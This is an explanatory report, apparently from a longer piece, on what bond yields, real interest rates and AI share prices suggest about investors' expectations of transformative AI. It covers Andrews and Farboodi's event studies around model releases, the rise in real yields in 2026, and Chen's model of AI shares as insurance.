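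When forecasters raised their 10-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the data, and by about 0.5 points on average. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. However, changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in real-rate changes, so other influences on rates are much larger in ordinary times.

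As an estimate of η, 0.5 is well below the value of about 2 that studies of consumption usually imply. Errors in measuring expected growth would pull the estimate towards zero, so the true response may be stronger. Even at 0.5, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 20 percent would add 9 percentage points to real rates, which would be easy to notice.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in a January 2023 post that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that investors did not treat explosive growth or extinction as the likely outcome. The effect of a 10 percent chance would have been almost impossible to distinguish from everything else that moves bond yields.

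### How yields moved when AI companies released new models

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it is repaid. If new AI models change what investors expect, long-term yields should change around the models' release dates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested this with major releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. It compared US Treasury yields 15 trading days before and after each release, then repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates.

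Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. For bonds of 10 years or longer, chance alone would produce an average change that large only 2 or 3 percent of the time. The individual movements were no bigger than usual, but they went in the same direction unusually often. Andrews and Farboodi had instead expected large movements both up and down, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them.

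Andrews and Farboodi's larger follow-up, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell by about 0.1 percentage points, including those on inflation-linked bonds. This time they sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases when the predicted arrival date of general AI moved closer, but did not change significantly around the 13 when it moved further away.

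The result is fairly robust but not overwhelming. After correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of getting such a result by chance is 4 percent with the 15-day window and 13 percent with a 30-day window. For the 17 releases that brought the forecast closer, the probabilities are 0.7 and 4 percent. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about the timing of releases, gives higher probabilities.

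Under the interest-rate formula, lower yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Bond prices cannot show which extreme investors had in mind, because an extra dollar is worthless both after extinction and in a world of unlimited abundance. If η is 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

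Taken literally, 30 such revisions would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the usual 2 percent. That is hard to believe, given that over roughly the same period professional forecasters raised their median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years from 1.3 to 1.8 percent, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi also find their figures surprisingly large and discuss several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields.

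The people who set bond prices may not be the people who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If AI enriches people who own risky assets, those who rely on wages may expect to consume less and so want to hold more bonds. In a related model by Ricardo Caballero, rates fall because AI makes rich people richer, and they save more of what they gain.

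Another possibility is that AI makes the government's debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If this were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change.

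None of these explanations clearly accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news overall. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly on average even around those releases.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit an explanation based on who gains from AI, if investors expect open models to spread the benefits more widely. It fits less well with the idea that every advance in AI lowers expected growth.

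### Why real yields were high in 2026

The falls around release dates were small compared with the later rise in yields. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that by August 2026, real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade.

Faster expected growth could explain part of this. A half-point increase, like the one in the productivity forecasts, should raise real rates by half a point if η is 1 and by a full point if η is 2. Econbrowser reports that the long-run real rate implied by the same forecasts rose by 0.7 points, from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent.

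Heavy borrowing is another likely cause. Robertson points to bond sales by both AI companies and governments, while National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) and Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* emphasise the AI companies. These companies borrow because they expect large profits, so their borrowing reflects optimism about AI. But it pushes up rates whether or not their data centres turn out to be profitable, and they could be profitable without economic growth of 20 percent.

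Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term Treasury yields on government deficits instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, those yields hardly moved, although they should have dropped if AI borrowing had been holding them up. He adds that companies are borrowing far less relative to their saving than they did in the technology boom around 2000. One week is a short test, and other news could have offset the effect. Still, the evidence also counts against the idea that hopes of AI-driven growth were keeping yields high, since those hopes presumably fell with the shares.

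Market data from the rest of November support the same conclusion. According to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese market report, the 10-year US inflation rate implied by bond prices fell from 2.36 to 2.15 percent that month. Inflation-linked bonds around the world lost more value than ordinary ones, which suggests that real yields rose even as investors grew more worried about a slowdown. The report attributes this partly to lower oil prices and to central banks that seemed more willing to raise rates.

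Yields are also far below what they would be if investors expected explosive growth. Brooks notes that long-term Treasury yields have risen above their levels from before the 2008 financial crisis, which were around 5 percent. Subtracting expected inflation of a little over 2 percent leaves a real yield of roughly 3 percent or slightly more. With ρ at 1 percent, a 3 percent real yield corresponds to expected consumption growth of 2 percent if η is 1, or 1 percent if η is 2. If part of the yield compensates investors for the risks of government debt, expected growth is lower still.

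### Why AI shares can be expensive without faster growth for everyone

High prices for AI shares may seem to show that investors expect rapid growth. But faster growth raises interest rates as well as future profits, and higher rates make those profits worth less today. If dividends grow in line with consumption, the formula implies

share price / yearly dividend = 1/[ρ + (η − 1) × growth].

With ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, shares cost 33 times their dividends when growth is 2 percent, but less than 5 times when it is 20 percent. If η is 1, growth does not affect this ratio. Individual companies' share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that a company that is not yet publicly traded might develop the most important AI, or a government might seize the profits. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 index nor the chip maker Nvidia's share price moved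 unusually during most of the release window.

AI shares could also be expensive because they work as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that makes the economy richer but most households poorer. Total consumption jumps by 50 percent, but the typical household's share of it halves, so its consumption falls by 25 percent. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, which makes their dividends 3.2 times as large.

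Those dividends arrive when the household needs them most. Chen sets risk aversion at 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much after the breakthrough (0.75 to the power −4). Households therefore pay extra for AI shares even though they expect to lose overall. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 0.5 percent, AI shares cost 15.5 times their dividends and other shares 11.1 times. At 1 percent, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3.

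The insurance is incomplete because much of the gain goes to founders' stakes and to companies that don't exist yet, which ordinary investors cannot buy. If they could buy these, most of the price difference would disappear. Extinction risk also makes the insurance less valuable. If one breakthrough in five kills everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times their dividends.

The same fear raises the value of safe bonds. In the version of Chen's model without extinction, a 1 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough lowers the safe interest rate by about 2 percentage points, even though it raises average growth in total consumption by half a point. Investors who expect rapid growth to benefit mostly other people can therefore drive AI share prices up and interest rates down.

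Chen's evidence that this is happening is weak. He compares the technology-heavy NASDAQ index with the S&P 500, which also contains many AI companies, and acknowledges that higher earnings explain part of the gap. Rich households own most shares and depend less on wages, so they may have little need for this insurance.

AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. He warns that a proposition about households blocking AI development holds only if extinction risk is left out. The price calculations do not depend on that proposition.

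### When interest rates could miss an explosion

Bond prices reflect expectations only if investors act on them. Ordinary savers need not foresee explosive growth, as long as professional traders do. A trader who expects it can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as others come to agree. But if others agree only just before growth explodes, the trader may have to finance the bet for decades, and the profit will be of little use because everyone will be either rich or dead. Experts can also be slow to react. In the first survey after ChatGPT's release, forecasters lowered their productivity outlook, and they began to raise it only a year later.

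The formula also assumes a constant η. If η rises as people get richer, expected growth should raise interest rates more than the table shows, so ordinary rates would be stronger evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth.

New goods have the opposite effect because they keep extra consumption valuable, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rates then need not rise. Rates also need not rise if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, since growth that raises everyone's consumption equally would leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged. In both cases, a higher risk of extinction would still raise rates.

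Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The formula depends on consumption, not total output, so machinery production can grow rapidly while the interest rate stays normal, as in the earlier example where consumer goods still need human labour.
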